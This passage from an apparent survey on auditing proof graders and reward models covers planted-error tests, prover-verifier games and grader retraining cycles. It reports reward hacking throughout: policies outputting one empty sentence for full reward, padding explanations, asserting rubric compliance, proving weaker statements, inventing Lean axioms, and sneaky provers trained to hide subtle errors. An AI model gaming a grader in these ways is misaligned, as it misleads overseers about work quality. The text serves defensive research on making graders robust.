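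They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers and found that the outcome depended mainly on the trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage:

| Trigger at the start | Goes with correct answers | Goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Accuracy levels off too early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Trigger spreads, accuracy levels off too early | Trigger fades, no lasting harm |

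The fading of rare, harmful triggers contradicts the selection formula, which predicts that any kind of response the checker always accepts will grow. One likely reason is that the models could already solve about a fifth of the problems, so correct answers were common enough to earn steady rewards, and learning to calculate on one problem helps on the next. This result is encouraging for graders of problems that the policy can often solve, but it is much weaker evidence about problems the policy almost never solves, which is where the worked example goes wrong. The triggers were also not very rare, since the team chose candidates that appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial responses.

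Another experiment shows why a tester can't rely on the overall miss rate. Training with a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth, on either side, made accuracy level off too early. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

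For proofs, this suggests recording which wrong proofs a grader accepts and whether a policy could write a correct proof with the feature that led the grader to accept them. A correct proof can open with a confident sentence, just as correct arithmetic could come with "Certainly", but it can't put a false lemma in place of the hard step.

### Auditing a checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues, whose models explained the decisions of access-control rules, tested each checker before training against it. Their method is close to planted-error testing. They wrote explanations with a known set of cited reasons, some accurate, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant reasons, and scored them with both the degraded checker and the exact one. From these scores they calculated two numbers:

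- **Selection error:** the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting one half.
- **Signed gap:** the checker's average score minus the true average, which is positive for an over-generous checker.

One of the degraded checkers rewarded an explanation if the reasons it cited were enough to force the decision. An explanation that cites every feature of the case always passes this check. The checker scored the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of comparisons, and it was over-generous. The team correctly predicted that training would lead the model to cite more and more features. In one run, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On cases held back from training, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision.

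A checker that looked only at whether the decision was right chose between explanations no better than chance, with a selection error of 50.4%. It soon gave every response full marks, so the model received no signal in 137 of the 150 training steps. Checkers that occasionally misread a cited reason slowed or reversed the model's improvement, depending on how often they misread. Checkers that gave the wrong scores but ranked responses nearly correctly did little harm.

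The audit proved more reliable than the team's informal expectations about a language-model judge. The judge, Claude Haiku, read the explanations and extracted the cited reasons. It scored the untrained model's explanations at 0.884 when the true value was 0.731, and the team expected training to exploit this overscoring. But the audit gave a selection error of only 9.0%, and the model trained on the judge's scores ended at 0.865, close to the 0.871 average for the exact checker.

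The audit's predictions were more reliable for the type of outcome than for its size. In the original runs, the team found that the damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that carried any signal. When they repeated the experiment in a different software framework, the constants of this relationship were far smaller. The padding checker lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten repeat runs. The team tested several possible causes, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none explained the gap. They had fitted the relationship after the original runs finished, so only the repeat runs tested it as a forecast.

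One forecast about the size of the loss did hold. The smallest loss, 0.017, came from a run with a weak starting model. After more preliminary training raised that model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the loss was 0.087. A policy apparently needs some competence to exploit a grader, so testing with a weak policy may make the grader look safer than it is.

The audit worked partly because the testers thought to include padding. An explanation in this task can only cite or omit each of ten features, so a tester can plan for every way of being wrong, which nobody can do for proofs. If a planted test leaves out the flaw the policy will find, the measured selection error will be too low, and the tester can't tell this from the number.

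Samples from the model itself can fill part of this gap. Gupta and Joshi describe Zhang's audit of test programs that check code. Sixteen responses per task were enough to predict where faulty tests would reward wrong code during training. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved reward. But the amount of wrong code that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps, so the model never learned to exploit the misses that the audit predicted.

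### A reward model tested both ways

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of fixed corruptions with training in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on competition problems with numerical answers. First they edited existing solutions or the questions and measured how the score changed. Then they trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the reward model's score as its only reward.

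They tested two families of reward model, but only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, went through both stages. From the Skywork family, they edited solutions for the version with seven billion parameters and trained against the version with 1.5 billion. The fixed tests gave these average changes in score for the Qwen model:

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Solution reworded, meaning unchanged | −0.01 |
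| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 |
| Unrelated question put in place of the original | −0.32 |
| Question removed | −0.07 |

When a policy was trained against this reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to give the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A tester who had tried only the first three edits would have thought well of the reward model, because it ignored style and reacted strongly to mathematical faults, although it missed many of the false assumptions.

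The reward model looks for the first error and scores a solution by its worst step, so it finds nothing to penalize in a response without any mathematics. None of the planted edits resembled such a response, because each left a full solution to score.

Removing the question lowered the score by only 0.07, so the reward model was mostly scoring the steps without checking whether they answered anything. The results for unrelated questions are less clear because Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model reliably noticed them and the Qwen model largely did not, but their summary statistics show a larger average drop in score for Qwen.

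Training against the smaller Skywork model produced a different failure. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The team reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing their mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on wording.

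These problems were very hard for such a small policy, much like the problem in the worked example. A proof grader that reads the whole text would presumably reject a single empty sentence, but it might not always, since Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training against an accept-or-reject judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seeds, mostly because the policy learned to write nothing.

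For judges that mark against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, the judge that did worse on a fixed test also did worse when a policy was trained against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared candidate judges with a panel of stronger models on 2,000 medical and scientific responses. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, 92%. The team then trained a policy against each judge and measured the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected. With the strong judge, the share was 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge in medicine, it rose from 39% to 65%, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

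Other studies in the survey support a coarse link between a judge's accuracy and the results of training with it. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A fixed test may therefore separate bad judges from good ones but not rank the good ones.

### Errors that policies have found

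The flaws that training makes common often don't resemble mathematical mistakes. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on a judge's marks increasingly wrote that its responses met the marking criteria, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. The judge could still give these responses high marks. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy solving school-level word problems learned to get higher marks from a small language-model judge by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags.

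A checker is sometimes both tested with planted errors and exploited by a policy trained against it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker by altering correct sequences of actions in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. When an early version of the checker was used as a training reward, the agent learned to write strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to accept wrong results. Altering valid actions would probably not have revealed this exploit. The developers fixed the fault by adding a check on style.

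For proofs, the best-documented candidate is a change to the problem itself. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to QED-Nano, describes a system of cooperating language models that searches for proofs of research problems. The paper reports that models sometimes proved something easier than the given statement by changing a quantifier, strengthening an assumption, weakening the conclusion or treating only a special case. The resulting argument can be entirely correct, so a grader that checks every step finds no error unless it also compares the statement proved with the one given.

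An and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, though they saw it in a finished system, not in a policy under training. It is still the kind of flaw that selection would favour. On a hard problem, proofs of an easier statement should be more common than correct proofs, and only a grader that checks the wording can keep them from spreading.

To deal with the problem, the system compares the statements word by word in a separate step. Its verifier, which used GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who had contributed the problems accepted all 17. That is a good result, but 17 proofs are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs.

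The same trick can work in Lean. When the Meituan LongCat Team trained *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model that writes Lean proofs, they supplemented the Lean compiler with checks for reward hacking. These checks look for proofs that alter the theorem, don't match its conditions, or contain axioms the model invented to get the proof accepted. One check compares the structure of the statement in the proof with that of the original. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another case, reported by Ren and colleagues, in which a Lean tactic sometimes failed to mark a proof as unfinished, so invalid proofs passed the compiler.

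Once somebody has found flaws like these, a tester can add them to a planted set. To plant a changed problem, the tester replaces the argument with a correct proof of a special case but leaves the final sentence claiming the full result. To plant a false claim of completeness, the tester deletes a key step and adds a statement that the proof covers everything the marking scheme requires. Neither edit changes a formula, so a test made up mainly of altered signs and numbers would miss both weaknesses.

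### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have measured whether planted errors predict how well a proof grader works as a reward. Gupta and Joshi suspect that, for graders in general, fixed tests understate how often a policy will find errors that the grader accepts, but they note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Their closest evidence is a grader without reference answers whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Those answers came from different models, not from a policy in training.

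The researchers would test several graders on the same planted errors, publish the predicted ranking, and then train copies of one policy against each grader, using the same problems and the same number of steps. Eight graders would be a reasonable number, because a rank correlation across eight has to reach about 0.74 to make chance an unlikely explanation. With five graders, the predicted and observed rankings would have to match perfectly. Each grader needs at least three training runs, because identical settings can lead to collapse in one run and not in the next.

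Experts would then do a blind check of a sample of the proofs each grader accepted, mixed with correct proofs and planted copies. They would name the first step that fails and note any argument that proves a different claim. They should also judge accepted proofs that the policy wrote before training, to show which flaws were already there.

The main result would be the share of accepted proofs that are wrong after training. The grader's detection rate on the trained policy's flawed proofs would be a poor substitute, because in the worked example it falls to 11% whether training succeeds or fails. The researchers could then compare how graders rank on the main result with how they rank on the planted test and on spontaneous errors from the starting policy. The ranking on spontaneous errors may be the better predictor.

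A follow-up test would show why any prediction failed. The researchers would take the flaws that had become common in the policy's proofs, plant them in correct proofs, and give those to the same grader. If the grader misses the planted flaws too, the original test lacked the right type of error, and adding it would improve the next test. If the grader catches them, something else in the policy's proofs, such as their wording or layout, must have hidden the flaw.

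With eight graders, three runs each and 50 proofs per run, experts would have to mark 1,200 proofs. This would take about 900 hours at the pace of the experts who marked university-level proofs for Gonzalez and colleagues. Fifty proofs per run are enough to distinguish a grader for which half of the accepted proofs are wrong from one for which a tenth are wrong, but not to separate two graders that differ by a few percentage points.

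The result would also depend on the starting policy. A stronger policy writes more correct proofs at the start, which protects it, but it can also write flaws that a weaker one never produces. A second set of runs with a different starting policy would show whether the planted-error test ranks graders in general or only for the policy that the researchers trained.

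## Flaws produced by a model trained to fool the grader

A policy rewarded for every accepted proof, right or wrong, finds the grader's weaknesses by accident. A tester can search for the same weaknesses deliberately by having a model write wrong proofs until the grader accepts one. These adversarial flaws can be of kinds that no tester thought to plant.

### Prompting, sampling and training

The simplest method is to prompt a model to write a subtly flawed answer. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives such a prompt for answers that a judge marks against a rubric. It tells the model to violate one criterion as subtly as it can and satisfy all the others, so that a reader who skims the answer passes it. The same instruction would work for proofs. For example, the model could leave a gap in the case analysis and make every other step exemplary. But the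 model gets no feedback from the grader while writing, so the result depends on how well the model predicts what the grader will overlook.

In sampling, the model writes many wrong proofs and the tester keeps those that the grader accepts. If the grader has an independent 2% chance of accepting each wrong proof, it will accept at least one in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

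The third method is to train the model with a reward that is high only if the proof is wrong and the grader accepts it. If acceptance alone earned the reward, the model would be an ordinary policy and could succeed by writing correct proofs.

| | Planted error | Policy-found error | Adversarial flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author aims at or is rewarded for | A flaw of a chosen type | Acceptance | Acceptance of a wrong proof |
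| Place | A step the tester chose | Often the step the policy cannot prove | Wherever the grader tends to miss it |
| Subtlety | Set by the tester | Only what acceptance requires | Grows with the search |
| Surrounding text | Mostly the correct seed proof | The policy's own style, altered by training | Written to support the flaw |

Ospanov and colleagues call TROJAN's proofs adversarial, but by this division the errors in them are planted, because the loop aims for a target mark and never uses the grader under test.

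Like a missed planted error, an adversarial flaw shows that a weakness exists but not that a policy would find it. A policy is not specifically trained to hide mistakes, and its exploits can be crude. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a single empty sentence earned full reward.

### How a prover-verifier game works

In a prover-verifier game, the grader trains against the model that tries to fool it. Anil and colleagues proposed such games in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted them to worked solutions of school-level word problems, mainly to make solutions easier for people to check.

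The prover is one language model that plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The verifier, which is the grader in this game, scores each solution. Both roles should produce solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong. The sneaky prover's prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

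Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains in both roles against this verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training mixture for the next round.

Both models go back to their starting parameters every round, so only the mixture of solutions carries over.

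A program compares each final answer with the known one to decide whether the solution counts as correct. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch. The prover's reward is then:

| Role | Right answer, V′ above 0 | Wrong answer, V′ above 0 | V′ at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V′ | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky | −V′ | V′ | −1 |

As the last column shows, a sneaky solution gets no reward for being wrong unless it is also more convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the verifier's score for any solution whose correctness matched its role, with a fixed penalty for the rest. This worked worse, probably because solutions written in the two roles soon differed in style. A very small classifier could still tell them apart late in training, so the verifier could score solutions by style without checking the mathematics.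 With the reward in the table, the classifier separated the roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the game in which the verifier commits to its scoring first and the provers then respond as well as possible. They prove that a stable outcome exists exactly when a helpful prover can always give a correct solution that the verifier accepts and no sneaky prover can get a wrong solution accepted. The proof assumes that the provers can produce any solution, so it gives no guarantee for real language models.

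### From obvious mistakes to subtle ones

In the first round, the sneaky prover's mistakes were easy to see. One problem gives a student three hours for three exams, with 45 minutes spent on the first and twice as long on the second. A sneaky solution calculated 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33. All three calculations are wrong, and the correct time for the third exam is 45 minutes.

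A solution from a later round had a single false calculation. In the problem, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and its remaining steps, which were correct, led to each person owing $100 instead of $75. Another solution from the same round had a more obvious error, giving November 11 days.

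Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds of training, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The errors were now confined to a small part of an otherwise sound solution, much as a planted error is. The team suggests using the sneaky prover to plant errors for training other critics.

The human evidence is weaker. In a pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each sneaky solution. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have hidden part of the decline, and fatigue would have exaggerated it.

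The main study, in which 75 contractors worked under a 45-second limit, covered only the helpful prover. The contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. When the team instead trained a prover only to get right answers, its solutions became steadily harder for contractors to judge.

The verifier also became harder to fool. After each round, the team trained new sneaky provers from scratch and counted how many training steps it took for these provers' wrong solutions to score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack for 8,000 steps from the second round on, while one a thousandth of the size could still be fooled until the fifth.

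Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust. The team suspects that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score, so its wrong solutions were policy-found errors. They trained each prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Later provers generally needed more training steps to reach that point. But when the team attacked these verifiers with sneaky provers, robustness had improved in only some cases. Training a grader against policy-found errors may therefore only partly protect it against deliberate ones.

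### Separating the solver from the explainer

The game reduces the prover's accuracy because the same model has to find the answer and convince a much smaller one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) reports that the earlier prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only on right answers. It proposes splitting the prover's job.

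A solver first trains only to get right answers and then stays fixed. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier accepts, without changing the answer. It earns a reward for a convincing text if the solver was right and a penalty if the solver was wrong. A sneaky translator sees the solver's solution and the true answer, and argues for a wrong answer. Because it has the true answer, it doesn't have to solve the problem to choose a wrong one.

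Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, again on school-level problems. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The split barely reduced accuracy, but the 22.3% figure probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of that game, and they note that their prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests a more robust verifier, though two rounds are limited evidence. Kim and Lee ran no study with people.

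The sneaky translator is the useful idea for testing graders. Like a tester who plants errors, it starts from an existing solution and has access to the ground truth, but it learns which flaws to write from the verifier's scores.

### Labelling a wrong proof without an answer key

Both games depend on final answers. A solution with the wrong answer must contain an error, so a program can label it as flawed. The labels are imperfect, because a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct, and the verifier learns to accept it. A proof problem often has no final answer to check, and a wrong proof usually ends with the same line as a correct one.

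Mistakes in the labels matter much more in an adversarial search than in a test with planted errors. Suppose 5% of the proofs a generator writes as "wrong" are actually valid, and the grader accepts 90% of valid proofs and 2% of flawed ones. Out of every 100 proofs, it then accepts an average of 4.5 valid ones and 1.9 flawed ones. About 70% of the apparent successes at fooling the grader are therefore correct proofs, and training the grader to reject them would make it worse.

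One solution is to start from false statements, since any complete proof of one is wrong. Lean can certify that a statement is false, which is much easier than checking a prose proof. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to disprove statements by removing a hypothesis from a theorem and having them search for a counterexample, along with a formal proof that it is one. For example, the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is an even prime. Any counterexample to the new claim must violate the removed hypothesis, so the method also rewards the models for proving that it does.

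Models write many proofs of false statements without being asked to deceive anyone. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-5 did so for 21.5% of the false statements whose true version it could prove and for 47.7% of the rest. They classified the responses by majority vote over three GPT-5-mini calls, which matched human labels on 95% of 250 responses. That accuracy is good for a benchmark but leaves enough errors for an adversarial search to amplify.

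These proofs can also be nearly sound. Gonzalez and colleagues gave models a problem whose statement turned out to be false. According to the expert, o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute the statement and then presented it as proved.

Proofs of false statements alone cannot make a proof grader robust, though, because it could learn to judge the conclusion and ignore the argument. It also needs flawed proofs of true statements, and labeling those is again a problem.

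Experts can label proofs, but slowly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, needed about 90 hours of work to label 864 olympiad-style proofs. At that pace, if a sneaky prover wrote 16 proofs for each of 1,000 problems, labelling them all once would take nearly 1,700 hours.

A model trained on expert labels, like the one *AdvancedMathBench* uses for its own scoring, could take over the marking, but the sneaky prover could then exploit that model's mistakes too. If the model wrongly calls some valid proofs flawed, the sneaky prover can earn full reward by writing valid proofs of that kind, without fooling the grader under test. The model in *AdvancedMathBench* rejected about a fifth of valid proofs, so such opportunities would be common.

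Formal checking gives exact labels only for proofs written in Lean, and the compiler could grade those itself. *Beyond Benchmarks* reported in May 2026 that models could not yet use Lean reliably on difficult research problems, and cited costs above $50 per problem for some systems. Lean could be used more narrowly to check the grader's objections. *Honesty Is a Race* describes work that rewards a model for a counterexample only if Lean confirms it. A grader trained this way would get reliable credit for refuting a false lemma, but not for noticing a missing step, which has no counterexample.

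### Drawing errors from the policy's latest proofs

A tester can also sample the proofs the policy currently writes, without planting errors or using an adversary. Suppose the policy wrote 10,000 proofs in the latest stage of training and the grader accepted 3,000. Experts read 200 accepted proofs and find 20 flawed, then read 200 rejected ones and find 190 flawed. The grader therefore accepted about 300 flawed proofs and rejected about 6,650, for a detection rate of 96%. But about 10% of the proofs it rewarded were wrong, and the experts can describe the flaws in those they read. Reading 400 proofs takes about 40 hours at the pace of Yang and colleagues' annotators.

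The sample has to be renewed during training because selection changes the mix of flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* instead combines two measurements taken before training: how often the judge accepts each known flaw and how often the starting policy writes it. At the scale of its experiments, the flaws occurred naturally too rarely for exploitation to begin.

Hard problems should make up a larger share of the sample. Many versions of GRPO divide each reward's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. If a grader accepts 8 of 16 proofs, each accepted proof gets a weight of 1. If it accepts only one, as is more likely on a hard problem, that proof gets a weight of 3.9. A wrongly accepted proof of a hard problem therefore has a particularly strong effect on the policy.

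### DeepSeekMath-V2's cycle

Shao and colleagues used the policy's new proofs to retrain the grader. They began with 17,503 contest problems. A language model wrote and revised proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader's reward in training was a product of three factors:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the report has the required form and 0 otherwise, s′ is the grader's score and s is the expert's. R_meta comes from the model that checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Experts had marked a set of the grader's reports to train this checker. Adding R_meta raised the average quality of reports on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The checker measured that quality, so experts might have found a smaller improvement.

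The proof generator trains against this grader and also assesses its own proofs. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. If the grader correctly gives a wrong proof 0, the generator earns 0 for claiming the proof is perfect and up to 0.24 for reporting its faults accurately, so the reward favors honesty. But if the grader misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, honesty lowers the reward, because a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect can earn 1.

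In each round, the team trains the grader first and then starts the generator from the grader's parameters. The generator's new proofs are harder to judge and become training data for the next grader, after automatic labelling:

1. The grader writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. Several checks of each report that claims an error decide by majority whether the error is real.
3. If enough reports with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
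4. If no report survives and none of the claimed errors is real, the proof gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling completely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Like any repeated grading, it helps with flaws that the grader finds occasionally. But a proof whose flaw the grader never finds gets the label 1, and the next grader earns a reward for accepting it.

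The generator starts from the grader's parameters, so the two probably share some blind spots. When An and colleagues had one model write and check proofs in separate calls, it often overlooked subtle flaws in its own work.

There is good evidence that the cycle did not drift badly. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs from a long search and gave the model full marks on five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Because these were the grader's top-scoring proofs, the result is weaker evidence about the error rate among ordinary accepted proofs during training.

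### ProofVerifier's varied training data

Yang and colleagues used varied proofs instead of a cycle. They built 20,904 labelled examples from olympiad and university competition problems and trained graders with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Four language models supplied most of the proofs by writing new ones, rewriting reference proofs or filling in key steps that the team had removed from them.

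Having a model fill in steps removed from a proof is a middle ground between planting errors and waiting for spontaneous ones. As with planted errors, the rest of the proof is correct, but the flaw is one the model made while trying to complete the argument. In one example, two players write S or O on a strip of 2,000 squares, and the first to spell SOS wins. The second player can win by setting a trap, which is two S's with two empty squares between them. The filled-in text describes the trap but asserts without proof that she can eventually build one.

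To label each proof, three models gave a total of five verdicts, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed. Human annotators then checked samples from each combination of problem source, method and model, and the team dropped any combination with unreliable verdicts. The team kept 18 of 30 combinations, in which the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time.

The checks were necessary because, in one rejected combination, humans agreed with only 8 of 17 unanimous verdicts that a proof was wrong. Requiring unanimity also limits what the graders can learn. A flawed proof is left out of the training data if one of the five verdicts is wrong, and is included as a correct proof if all five are. The training data therefore has the fewest examples of the flaws an adversary would look for.

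Each grader was rewarded in training for reaching the right final verdict. The standard GRPO weighting gave short approvals too much influence, so the reviews shrank until they were nearly empty, while the reward still looked good. The team corrected the weighting and used another model to cancel rewards for garbled reviews.

On 238 human-labelled proofs, average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the smallest grader and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the largest. The smallest grader's detection rate on the 97 flawed proofs rose from about 44% to 57%, while its false alarm rate stayed near 10%. On versions of the proofs rewritten in the terse style of an online forum, accuracy was only 58.2%. Accepting every proof would score 59% if the rewriting kept the original mix of correct and flawed proofs.

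### Holding out a family of flaws

A grader that trains on flaws, like those that Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned, may learn to check proofs or only to recognise those flaws. To find out which, a tester can remove one whole family, such as false lemmas, from the training data and test the grader on it afterwards. The following figures are invented:

| Grader | False lemmas detected | Correct proofs rejected |
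|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 40% | 10% |
| Hardened on every family except false lemmas | 46% | 10% |
| Hardened on every family | 85% | 10% |

Training on false lemmas raised detection by 45 points, but only 6 of those points came from learning about other flaws. A policy that found a new kind of flaw would face a grader that performs more like the second row than the third. The tester should repeat this for each family, use new seed proofs for the test, and have a different model write the test flaws so that the grader can't recognise the author's style.

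In the closest existing experiment, Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with provers trained on two reward schemes that the game had not used. These attacks also took longer to succeed after each round, so some of the robustness carried over. But every attacker started from the same model and worked on the same kind of school problem, so the new schemes may have produced familiar flaws.

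Yang and colleagues removed one source of variety at a time from their training data. Training on proofs generated in only one way lowered the smallest grader's accuracy from 76.8% to 69.9%, below the untrained model's 71.6%. This supports training on varied data, but the test set contained the same kinds of proof throughout, so no kind was new to the grader.

They also compared their smallest grader with OPC-R1-8B, which Dekoninck and colleagues trained from the same base model on *The Open Proof Corpus*:

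| Grader | Yang and colleagues' test | *The Open Proof Corpus* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% |

Each trained grader did best on the test that resembled its training data. OPC-R1-8B did worse than the base model on the other test.

A test set stops measuring how well a grader finds flaws once the grader has trained on those flaws, because it may just recognise them. The same can happen more slowly if the developers never train on the test set but use it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions all have a true detection rate of 80% and the developers test each on 200 flawed proofs. If the results vary independently, the best version will, by luck alone, score about 84% on average.

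The remedy is to use each set of flaws for a limited time. After a round of training, the tester can move the old test flaws into the training data and draw new ones from the policy's latest proofs. One family of flaws should stay out of both the training data and these tests until the developers have chosen the final grader, and they should test on it only once.
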